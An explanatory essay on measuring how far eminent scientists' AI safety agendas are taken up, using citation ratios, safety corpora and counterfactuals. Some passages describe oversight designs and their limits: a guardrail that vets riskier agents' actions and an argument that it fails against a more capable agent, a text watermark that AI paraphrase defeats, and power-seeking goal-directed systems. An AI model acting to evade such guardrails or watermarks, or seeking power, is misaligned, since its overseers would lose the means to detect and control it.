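# Measuring the research influence of eminent scientists' AI safety agendas

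## The agendas, and what counts as influence

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because a system pursues a goal nobody intended. Over the past decade, several scientists already eminent for other work have entered the field with their own research programmes. Their reputations attract press coverage, donors and students, which makes their effect on research hard to measure. A programme can be mentioned thousands of times even if hardly anyone changes what they work on.

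We call such a scientist an eminent entrant. An agenda is a research programme with a stated problem, a proposed approach and work that others could take up. Its seed papers are the fixed list of publications that set it out, and tracing its influence starts from them.

### Five cases

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has the oldest of the five proposals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., June 2016), with Russell as senior author, describes a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible rewards and learns from what the human does. Under these rules the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so a designer doesn't have to program either aim. An older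 method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals by watching them act as if alone. But someone who makes coffee as fast as possible teaches an onlooker little about making coffee, while a good teacher would stop to show where the spare supplies are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is in general not part of the best joint strategy. They also reduced the two-player problem to a planning problem for one agent, which is far easier to solve, though still hard.

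Researchers now mostly call these assistance games. A developer who adopted the agenda would build an assistant that keeps an explicit estimate of what its user wants and asks or waits when the estimate is too uncertain to act on. *AssistanceZero* (2025), an example of the technical work involved, extended the approach from toy problems with about ten possible goals to a Minecraft-like building environment with roughly 10^400 goals.

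Scott Aaronson came to AI safety from quantum complexity theory, a move he discussed with Filan (2023) while spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist. He explained his proposal, a hidden statistical watermark in AI text, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible token, and the server draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a pseudorandom one, using a cryptographic function whose key only the company holds. The function favours choices that raise a certain score, summed over every short run of consecutive tokens. The text looks ordinary to readers without the key, but anyone with the key can add up the score and find it anomalously high.

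Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype of the watermark, which needed only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. The signal survives small edits but, as Aaronson conceded, not a paraphrase by another AI. In the same lecture, Aaronson also suggested a cryptographic off-switch for AI systems, but only the watermark had running code. Adoption of the watermark would be easy to recognise, because a company would be sampling text this way in a product that people use and somebody would have a detector. Aaronson hoped to see that in future GPT releases.

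In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI by mathematical proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the facts that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it takes a lot. Tegmark and Omohundro want software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification, and hardware that can run only such software. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and the proofs, but the finished code would generally not be a neural network. They end with challenge problems and invite readers to work on them. One of the paper's examples is to prove that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

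Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) widened this into a family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the model and the specification, and they concede that "harm" is not easy to formalise. An adopter would publish all three parts for a real system and deploy it only if the verifier certifies it.

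Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that the danger comes from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through action, and that a system could be highly capable without it. Their design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. They foresaw it helping scientists, checking the proposed actions of riskier AI agents, and assisting research on safer superintelligence. The paper makes its case without equations.

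### What the 2026 safety argument proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the equations, and its July version is the fullest statement of the agenda. The system has three stages. The first rewrites raw text so that "someone claimed x" and "x is true" become different statements, which lets the system treat human writing as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to copy. The second trains a Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign given those data. Training must never reward a prediction for what happens after its release. The third uses ordinary, auditable code to decide what to release, and withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

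The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that even behind this guardrail would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit. Sort all possible Predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The proof averages over the bands and takes a few lines. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the theorem as "algebraic" once the reader grants that a finite C_bad exists. If the product of the two terms exceeds one, the bound is empty, so everything depends on why they should be small.

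The paper's reason for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^-20000. The paper presents this calculation as a heuristic, and its theorem does not assume independence. A Predictor that misreads one manipulative conversation will probably misread others like it, and such correlated errors could make the true share enormously larger. Its reason for C_bad is that no training signal points towards harmful outcomes, so any drift towards dangerous Predictors would have to be accidental.

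The rewriting stage is only a list of requirements, with no algorithm, and nobody can compute either term of the bound in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not establish it. The safety case also assumes that the guardrail is adequate when the Predictor is perfect. The argument does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

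These gaps are useful for measurement because others could work to fill them. An outside group could write the missing algorithm or try to bound R_shell for one threat. A company could put a predictor of this kind in front of its agents and let it block actions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with such a guardrail.

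### Hinton's proposal and the definition of an agenda

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the last of the five proposals at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued that people should stop planning to dominate machines more intelligent than themselves and should instead give them "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his view that a mother controlled by her baby is the only existing model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton added that he did not know, technically, how to give machines such instincts. He has kept returning to the idea, including in the Vienna Gödel Lecture, which *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (TU Wien Informatics, 2026) dates to 23 October 2026.

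Hinton's mother-child proposal identifies a problem and outlines an approach, but it does not meet the rest of the definition because it offered no model, experiment or list of open questions that another researcher could start from. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes a November 2025 exchange in which Hinton was asked whether work on the proposal had started and answered "Not really". The following June he told Fortune (2026) that "Everybody's going for more intelligence" when they should also be making beings that care about us.

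Balogh's November 2026 preprint shows how much a follower of Hinton had to add to his agenda. In the preprint's tiny simulated world, people get thirsty and the water may be poisoned. A network learns to score how acceptable each action is to the person affected, and a veto stops the network's own reward from overriding that score. In the tests, the networks protected this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. None of these mechanisms came from Hinton, and Balogh reverses his metaphor by arguing that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. Hinton supplied the aim and two claims that others could examine, that capability and care are separable and that a caring system would not want to switch off its care. Balogh found support for the first claim but has no general result on the second.

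So a proposal can fall short of being an agenda and still lead to research. It makes sense to score Hinton's suggestion on the same scale as the others but never to pool it with them. Its score can then indicate how much attention a very famous scientist attracts to an idea with little technical content, though only very roughly, because it is a single case and its audience was largely journalists and conference-goers.

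### The person, the warning and the agenda

Hinton's case also shows why "influence" needs dividing into that of the person, the warning and the agenda. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, an account of a talk in May 2026, has all three: a celebrated scientist on stage, a call to ban the development of superintelligence, and the maternal proposal. A conference that invites Hinton because he is famous shows the influence of the person. If a student hears him put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and then takes up safety research unrelated to his proposal, that shows the influence of the warning. The warning's influence may well matter more to the world than any research programme, but it isn't evidence that anyone took up his idea. What follows considers only the influence of the agenda.

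Scientists are often cited for work outside their agendas. The 2026 Scientist AI paper cites Russell's book *Human Compatible* and Omohundro's work on the basic drives of AI systems, both for the argument that goal-directed machines tend to seek power. It cites neither the 2016 paper on assistance games nor the 2023 paper on provable safety. Counting citations by surname would therefore credit two agendas that the paper does not draw on, while counting citations to seed papers would credit neither.

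### Four rungs of influence

Within the influence of an agenda there are degrees, and each needs a sign that two people reading the same document would agree on.

| Rung | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Noticed | The work names or describes the agenda, and its own argument would stand unchanged if an editor cut the passage. |
| Engaged with | The work makes a claim about the agenda that could be wrong, such as an objection, a test or a detailed comparison. |
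| Used | A definition, method or result from the agenda is a working part, and nobody could state the main finding without it. |
| Changed the direction of work | Dated records show a group, company or funder doing something else before, and continuing with the agenda afterwards. |

Scientist AI illustrates the lower rungs. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it respectfully and calls it complementary to wider checks on a system, but those checks do not depend on it, so the agenda has been "noticed". *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) fits "engaged with" because it applies its own theorems on filtering to Bengio's guardrail. It argues that the filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt if the agent behind it is more powerful than the Scientist AI, and that if the two are equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would run the untrusted one. Whether or not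 it is hostile, this is a substantive citation, meaning one in a paper that uses, extends, tests or argues with the cited work.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is a clear case of use because its theorems could not be stated without Russell's game. It studies repeated play of the game and gives efficient algorithms by which the human and the assistant learn to achieve nearly 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result. It also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

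Some papers fall between two rungs. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has a section matching its components to Bengio's, in which one network fills the role of the Predictor and a search procedure fills part of the role of the surrounding code. The match is close, but the paper presents its method as complementary to Scientist AI, and the method works without it. A coder who cannot decide between two rungs should choose the lower one, which here is *engaged with*.

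A single paper cannot establish the highest level of influence, a change in direction. A roboticist who writes one paper about assistance games and then returns to robot arms has used the agenda but has not changed direction. Evidence of a change comes from publication histories, job advertisements, budgets and product releases, and it has to include the period before the seed paper appeared.

The bottom rung of this ladder is attention, meaning notice that doesn't change anyone's research. The rungs from *used* upward are adoption, meaning the use of an agenda's problem, method or result in work that would have been different without it. Criticism falls between attention and adoption.

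### Affiliated and independent

A rung records what happened to an idea, regardless of who was responsible. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the 2016 game to a robot that serves several people with conflicting wishes. This is plainly use, but Russell and Hadfield-Menell are two of the paper's four authors. Work like this shows that a programme is active but gives little evidence of whether it has persuaded anyone else.

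A coder can separate the two groups with public records. A person is affiliated with an agenda if any of these holds at the time of the work:

1. The person is an author of a seed paper, or a seed paper names the person as having built part of what it describes.
2. The person has written another paper with the eminent entrant, and that paper has no more than twenty authors.
3. The person has been the entrant's student, postdoctoral researcher or employee, or has worked for an organisation that the entrant founded or runs.
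4. The person has held a grant from the entrant or from such an organisation.

Anyone who is not affiliated is independent. A person who becomes affiliated stays affiliated, and a paper with at least one affiliated author counts as affiliated. The independent share of any measure is the part that comes from independent people divided by the whole. Doubtful cases count as affiliated, so this share will tend to be too low.

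The limit of twenty authors is a convention, and a careful study would check whether its results hold under a different limit. Some limit is necessary because Bengio has led international reports with very long author lists, and without one a large part of the field would count as affiliated with him. Kirchner, who built the watermarking prototype, is affiliated with Aaronson's agenda under the first test. OpenAI's managers are not, because Aaronson was a visitor there and did not run the company, so if they decided to ship the watermark, that would count as independent. Balogh, at Semmelweis University in Hungary, appears to meet none of the tests for Hinton.

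These agendas are hard to separate because the eminent entrants work with one another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, and it lists earlier work by each of these four as central examples of the approach. Funding also connects them, since the 2026 Scientist AI paper acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The 2025 edition of Shallow Review, a catalogue of safety research, has separate entries for assistance games, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI, but it names LawZero under guaranteed-safe AI.

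Under this rule, praise from one of these four for another's agenda is never independent. The rule also means that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has to serve as a seed paper only for the agenda named in its title, since otherwise a single citation of it would count toward three agendas.

### Two counterfactuals

Even independent use may not be an effect of the agenda, because the same researchers might have done the same work without it. Identifying what an agenda caused requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Two counterfactuals are relevant, and they answer different questions.

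In the first, nobody proposes the agenda. How different research would then look depends on how much related work was already under way, and for assistance games there was a good deal. *AssistanceZero* credits their introduction jointly to the 2016 paper and to Fern and colleagues, who in 2014 had studied a helper that does not know its user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that model as a special case of theirs. They treated the human as a player who can choose to teach, whereas Fern and colleagues had made the human part of the environment. A paper that relies on teaching therefore owes more to the 2016 agenda than one in which a machine only guesses a goal.

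Provable safety has an even longer past. Tegmark and Omohundro trace proof-carrying code to a 1998 thesis, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) already quoted sceptics who doubted that "provably safe" general AI was feasible. Something close to Hinton's aim was also already being discussed. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for a mathematical account of an AI that loves humanity.

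The second counterfactual keeps the agenda and changes the author. The same seed papers appear, word for word, under a name that nobody knows. Sociologists of science have a term, the Matthew effect, for the extra credit that well-known scientists receive for work of the same quality, and this comparison would isolate it. Write Y for the adoption that actually occurred, Y₀ for what would have occurred with no agenda, and Yᵤ for what would have occurred with an unknown author. Then

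Y − Y₀ = (Yᵤ − Y₀) + (Y − Yᵤ)

The left side is everything the agenda changed. The first bracket is the contribution of the ideas, and the second is the contribution of the name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 independent papers use an agenda. Of these, 40 would have contained much the same work without it, and 70, including those 40, would have appeared if an unknown author had proposed it. The agenda then accounts for 60 papers, 30 due to the ideas and 30 due to the name. Donations and staff that came because of the author's reputation count toward the name, since an unknown author would have had only the text.

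Neither Y₀ nor Yᵤ is observable, and the best available substitutes are similar proposals from less famous people. Shallow Review lists one that resembles Hinton's, under the heading of brain-like AI safety. In it, Steve Byrnes studies how brain circuits produce social and moral instincts, hoping to use the answer in AI. The match is imperfect because Byrnes offers a research programme and Hinton offered an analogy. Even so, if Hinton's version drew more notice, the difference in content could hardly explain it, and fame would be an unlikely reason for Byrnes's version to draw more use.

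## Counting citations from safety research

Researchers acknowledge earlier work by citing it, so a citation count is the usual first measure of influence. A scientist's career total, though the easiest figure to find, doesn't show how much influence an agenda has had. Time's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist. He earned that standing with work on neural networks, most of it much older than Scientist AI, and people would still cite it if he had never written about safety. If a scientist with a million citations publishes an agenda that collects 400, the career total rises by 0.04 per cent, too little to notice among the citations that the older papers keep collecting.

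Russell's total would mislead more subtly, because some of his older work is close to his agenda. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mapped the field for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In their map, one of the three most cited papers on how machines can learn what people want was a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning. It appeared sixteen years before assistance games, and a roboticist who cites it may never have heard of them.

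### From seed papers to independent citations

The count should therefore start from the seed papers. Whoever does the counting should fix the list before looking at any totals, to avoid adding a paper because it was heavily cited. For assistance games, Filan (2021) interviewed Hadfield-Menell about three papers that would make a reasonable list: the 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, and *Inverse Reward Design*. For Scientist AI, the list would be the February 2025 paper and the 2026 safety argument. A paper that cites two seed papers from the same agenda counts once.

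Citation databases do not normally list lectures or conference remarks, so Aaronson's watermark and Hinton's suggestion have no seed paper to count from.

The next step is to build the safety corpus, the set of publications that count as AI safety research. Researchers use it to decide which of the agenda's citations qualify, then compare the number of those citations with the size of the corpus. They have to use the same corpus for both purposes, because the ratio means little if they pick out the safety papers among the citations by hand but take the size of the field from a looser automatic search.

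The next step is to list every paper that cites a seed paper and remove duplicates. Many papers, including the assistance-games paper, exist as both a preprint and a conference paper. Its preprint lists the authors in the order Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell, while the conference's record puts "Stuart J Russell" second and Dragan last. A program that compared author lists letter by letter would count these as two papers and split the citations between them.

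CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has a workable rule for identifying duplicates, which it uses to merge records from five sources into a corpus of more than 280 million articles. According to ETO's *Documentation* of that corpus, the software strips accents, punctuation and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as one article if they share any two of title, abstract, reference list and permanent identifier, or any one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. Duplicates among the citing papers need to be merged in the same way, or a group that posts a preprint and later publishes it will be counted as two adopters.

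Last, the counter sets aside every paper with an affiliated author. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues has thirteen authors, all affiliated with Scientist AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has 93 authors, including two of those thirteen, Bengio and Mindermann, so a citation of Scientist AI in that report would count as affiliated. Hadfield-Menell, whom Filan interviewed shortly before he left Berkeley for MIT, is affiliated with assistance games. A paper he writes with his MIT students is therefore affiliated too, while one that those students write without him is normally independent.

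### Three ratios and a worked example

Let C be the number of distinct papers that cite the seed papers, S the number of those that belong to the safety corpus, I the number of those S papers with no affiliated author, and N the size of the whole safety corpus. Then

safety share = S / C

independent share = I / S

penetration = I / N

In an invented example, 400 papers cite an agenda, and 120 of them are among the 5,000 papers in the safety corpus. Of the 120, 45 have an affiliated author, which leaves 75 independent papers. The safety share is 120/400, or 30 per cent, the independent share is 75/120, or 62.5 per cent, and penetration is 75/5,000, or 1.5 per cent.

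A low safety share means most citations come from outside safety research. These can reflect real influence, for instance on roboticists who build better assistants, so any results should list the 280 papers outside the corpus separately. A low independent share means the scientist's own circle produces much of the apparent activity. Of the three measures, only penetration accounts for the size of the field.

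Whether 1.5 per cent is a lot depends on what else the field contains. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of the 2,328 safety papers it identified, 28 per cent were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only 27 papers, or 1.2 per cent, were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. An agenda with 1.5 per cent penetration would be cited by more papers than that whole specialty produced. But citing an agenda takes far less effort than working on it, and a citation may not reflect real use.

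### Papers of the same age and field

A 2016 paper has had nearly nine more years than a 2025 paper to collect citations, and the number of people who might cite it has grown sharply in that time. The LessWrong analysis counted nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A single citing paper would have been 11 per cent of the total in 2019 and 0.1 per cent in 2026. Citation habits in AI have also changed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers thirteen conferences from 2000 to 2024, dates the acceleration in citations to after 2013, and especially after 2015.

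Penetration is better calculated separately for each year in which the citing papers appeared. Three-quarters of the safety papers in the LessWrong analysis date from 2025 and 2026, so a pooled figure mostly describes those two years. The count should also start only once the seed paper was available to cite.

Average citation counts are a poor benchmark even within one field and period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, so a paper with 20 would be above the AI average but below the safety average. But a few highly cited articles raise the safety average. ETO's newest figures, on the *AI Safety* page of its Research Almanac, show that 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 averaged 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 were in the most-cited tenth of safety articles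 worldwide for their year, and they averaged 235.3. These figures imply that about a seventh of the American articles received two-thirds of the citations, while the rest averaged around 18.

Ranking a seed paper among safety papers from the same year avoids this problem. ETO's percentiles for individual articles need adjustment because they compare each article with everything published that year in every discipline.

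### Drawing the safety corpus

ETO defines safety research most broadly. Its *How we define AI safety tools* covers research on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real conditions. That includes explainability, bias and robustness to noisy data as well as alignment with human values. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by this definition and used them to develop a classifier. In testing, 73.1 per cent of the articles it marked as safety research were marked correctly, and it found 79.8 per cent of all the safety articles. When a second person labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels agreed only 75 per cent of the time, so a better classifier would not remove all of the uncertainty.

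The American articles on the Almanac page make up 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave a figure of about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022. If the error rates from testing hold throughout, about 15,000 of the 56,000 are not safety research, and the classifier has missed about 10,000 articles that are. These errors partly cancel in the total but may not do so among the few hundred papers that cite one agenda.

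ETO's definition also normally excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. The Scientist AI paper may therefore fall outside the corpus. That alone is not a problem, because a seed paper need not belong to the corpus, but many replies to such a paper are likely to be of the same kind and would be excluded too.

A keyword search is simpler, but its results depend heavily on the choice of words. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety terms caught 91 per cent of safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3 per cent. Only 13 per cent of NeurIPS papers passed the search in the full run, so most of the false positives in the test were probably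 ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that passed. It kept 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms.

Those terms would cover the five agendas very unevenly. The terms Roytburg and Miller print include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees", which suit provable safety, but none refers to assistance games or watermarks. A paper on watermarking AI text could easily match the ethics term "synthetic content" but no safety term. It would then be classified as pure ethics research, and its citation would not count toward Aaronson's agenda.

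Toner and Acharya worked from clusters of papers linked by citations, which CSET had already mapped across all of science. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, then read titles and abstracts and kept eight in which at least 40 per cent of a sample looked relevant. The eight held 15,197 papers, under 1 per cent of AI research. This method can pick up work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. But it is partly circular for measuring citations, because a paper's citations help determine its cluster, so citing an agenda can bring a paper into the corpus. The clusters also change over time. CSET updated its map before Toner and Acharya published, and the clusters they described no longer existed in the same form.

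This method would give odd results for assistance games. The three nearest clusters, on reward learning, consisted largely of work on robots, and Toner and Acharya thought that much of it was done for reasons other than safety. For one of these clusters, they estimate the relevant share at 81 per cent in their main text but 56 per cent in an appendix.

Reading every paper gives more control but keeps the corpus small. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and added papers by following references from eleven influential ones. They began with 2,783 papers and kept 383. The risk these papers addressed most often was noise and outliers in data, which has little to do with any of the five agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, is also a hand-built list, but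 it is organised by agenda.

A researcher can also classify every paper from a fixed list of venues. Silva and Oduro (2026) did this in *Whose Safety?*, using a language model to apply their definitions to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems and put work on the robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class. They counted 2,182 safety papers, whose share of all papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The LessWrong analysis used a different model and only three of those conferences, and found shares of 0.7 and 6.1 per cent for the same years. Such close agreement between two separate teams is a good sign for the method, although they could have reached similar shares by selecting different papers.

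The table below shows what happens to the invented agenda's 75 independent papers when only the size of the corpus changes.

| Corpus | Method and period | Safety papers | Penetration of 75 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Hand screening, to November 2023 | 383 | 19.6% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten venues, language model, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three venues, language model, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 3.2% |
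| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve venues, keywords and language model, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.6% |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters, published 2022 | 15,197 | 0.5% |
| *AI Safety* (ETO) | Trained classifier, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 0.13% |

The highest figure is almost 150 times the lowest. In practice the 75 would change too, since a wider corpus includes more of the citing papers, but not by enough to close the gap. Even if all 400 citing papers were independent safety research by ETO's definition, penetration would be only 0.7 per cent. A penetration figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its corpus. Comparing several agendas in the same corpus can be informative if the comparison is repeated in a narrow corpus and a broad one. If the agendas rank in a different order in the two, the data do not support a ranking.

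The periods these studies cover matter as much as their definitions. Bengio and colleagues posted the Scientist AI paper on 21 February 2025, after the ETO figures end and well after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search, so its penetration in either corpus would be zero however popular the agenda had become. Roytburg and Miller's data include 2025 but not that year's NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest conferences.

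### What the databases leave out

Much safety research never reaches a conference. The LessWrong analysis found only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm. It found five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the result. The analysis lists as a limitation that conference proceedings miss workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of the field.

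Broader databases include the preprints but generally not forum posts. Bengio and colleagues also presented Scientist AI on the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss one another's work. Someone who refutes the proposal in a comment there, or starts a project because of it, does not add to its citation count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, though they call them central platforms for parts of the safety community.

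Work inside companies is even harder to recover. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac warns that commercial research may never appear in public and that nobody knows how much of it there is. Aaronson's agenda is the most exposed to undercounting, since a company could build his watermark into a product without publishing a paper. Bengio's guardrail is also exposed, because its natural users are companies that run AI agents. Assistance games are probably the least exposed, because researchers who follow that approach tend to write mathematical or experimental papers of the kind that conferences accept. Russell's agenda therefore has an advantage over the other four in a comparison based on citations.

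### Citation counts for the seed papers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a reliable, dated citation total for the seed papers of either assistance games or Scientist AI, or a breakdown of their citations by safety venue. Running totals are available from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and NASA ADS. The preprint record of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues links to all three but doesn't display a total. These services differ in what they index, and their totals change as they add papers, so a number copied from one of them is of little use without the date.

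A researcher could produce the missing split without much difficulty. The open publication database OpenAlex records citations between works. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free file, updated monthly, that labels works in OpenAlex as AI safety research or not. The researcher could look up both records of the 2016 paper, merge the lists of works citing it, add ETO's labels and remove the affiliated authors by hand. This would give all three ratios for assistance games, and the same steps would work for Scientist AI. The LessWrong analysis lists a study of citation networks among its possible next projects.

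Anyone who does this should save a copy of the data. In ETO's release for 2018 to 2023, American authors had contributed to 30 per cent of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500. The next release moved the period forward by one year, and the American number fell to 11,829 even though the field was growing. Research can hardly have shrunk that much, so the cause is probably a revision of the records. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations.

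### Co-authorship as an alternative

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead of citations to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. They argue that citations are a noisy and imperfect sign of how people receive a work, and that they run in only one direction. Writing a paper together is direct collaboration and, in their view, shows full engagement with a co-author's research agenda. By this measure the two fields are largely separate, with 83.1 per cent of collaborations staying inside one or the other.

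They have a point that citing a paper takes less effort than writing one together, since adding a reference takes a minute and a joint paper usually takes months. A measure without a direction also makes sense for their question, because distance is the same from both ends. But influence runs from an earlier work to a later one, as a citation does, while a joint paper leaves open which author influenced the other.

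Co-authorship also errs in both directions as a measure of the five agendas' influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* creates 4,278 pairs of co-authors. One pair is Bengio and Kasirzadeh, whose review argues against treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk. Signing the same report is no evidence that either has taken up the other's programme. Roytburg and Miller's corpus excludes reports of this kind, but the problem would remain for any scientist with many collaborators. In their network, 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from what the researchers work on. A researcher may therefore be close to Bengio in such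 a network only because Bengio publishes with many people.

Conversely, a co-authorship count would record no connection between Hinton and Balogh, who built an experiment around Hinton's mother-child proposal but had not written anything with him. More fundamentally, co-authorship with the eminent entrant mostly identifies the people the independent share is meant to exclude.

Roytburg and Miller concede that their method misses the passive influence that citations capture. Their own paper is a small example of influence that both methods miss. They list a 2025 TED talk by Bengio among the works they consulted when choosing their safety terms. But they do not cite the Scientist AI paper and, as far as their paper shows, have not written with him, so he scores zero on both co-authorship and citations to seed papers.

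Co-authorship is more useful as a second step, once the independent citing papers have been identified. Linking papers that share an author shows how many separate groups they come from. If the invented agenda's 75 papers came from three laboratories, one professor's departure could end a third of the activity. The same number from forty laboratories would be much stronger evidence that the idea had spread.

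## What a citation was for

All 75 independent papers in the invented example cite the agenda, but the count doesn't show how many of their authors would have worked differently without it. One way to find out is to ask them. Nobody appears to have done this for an AI safety agenda, but Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) did it for science in general in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*.

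### What citing authors reported

In early 2018, Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers from 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. They drew the first reference from every level of the citation rankings in 15 fields. The second was from the same field and year as the first where possible. About 15 per cent finished the survey, which produced data on 17,154 references from 9,380 people.

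The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. There were five possible answers:

1. Very minor: the paper would have been very similar without the reference.
2. Minor: it affected a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion.
3. Moderate: it affected an important part, such as an additional analysis.
4. Major: it affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method.
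5. Very major: it motivated the entire project.

With self-citations left out, 54 per cent of references fell into the two lowest groups and 17.6 per cent into the two highest.

Highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence on the people who cited them. Teplitskiy and colleagues fitted a model that compared references cited by the same person, since people differ in what they call major. The predicted chance of major influence was 6.2 per cent for a reference with one citation, 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. The model holds other characteristics fixed, so the ratios between these figures are more informative than their levels. In many fields the chance hardly changed between zero and 100 citations, so a difference of a few dozen citations between two young seed papers is weak evidence of how deeply either influenced the people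 who cited it.

The survey also included an experiment in which a random 15 per cent of respondents saw the reference's true citation count and its rank in its field before rating its quality from 1 to 99. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, this information lowered the average rating of overall quality by 2.9 points and of generalisability by 4.9. Ratings of papers in the top half hardly changed. Citation counts therefore affect how good a paper seems, mainly by making little-cited papers look worse.

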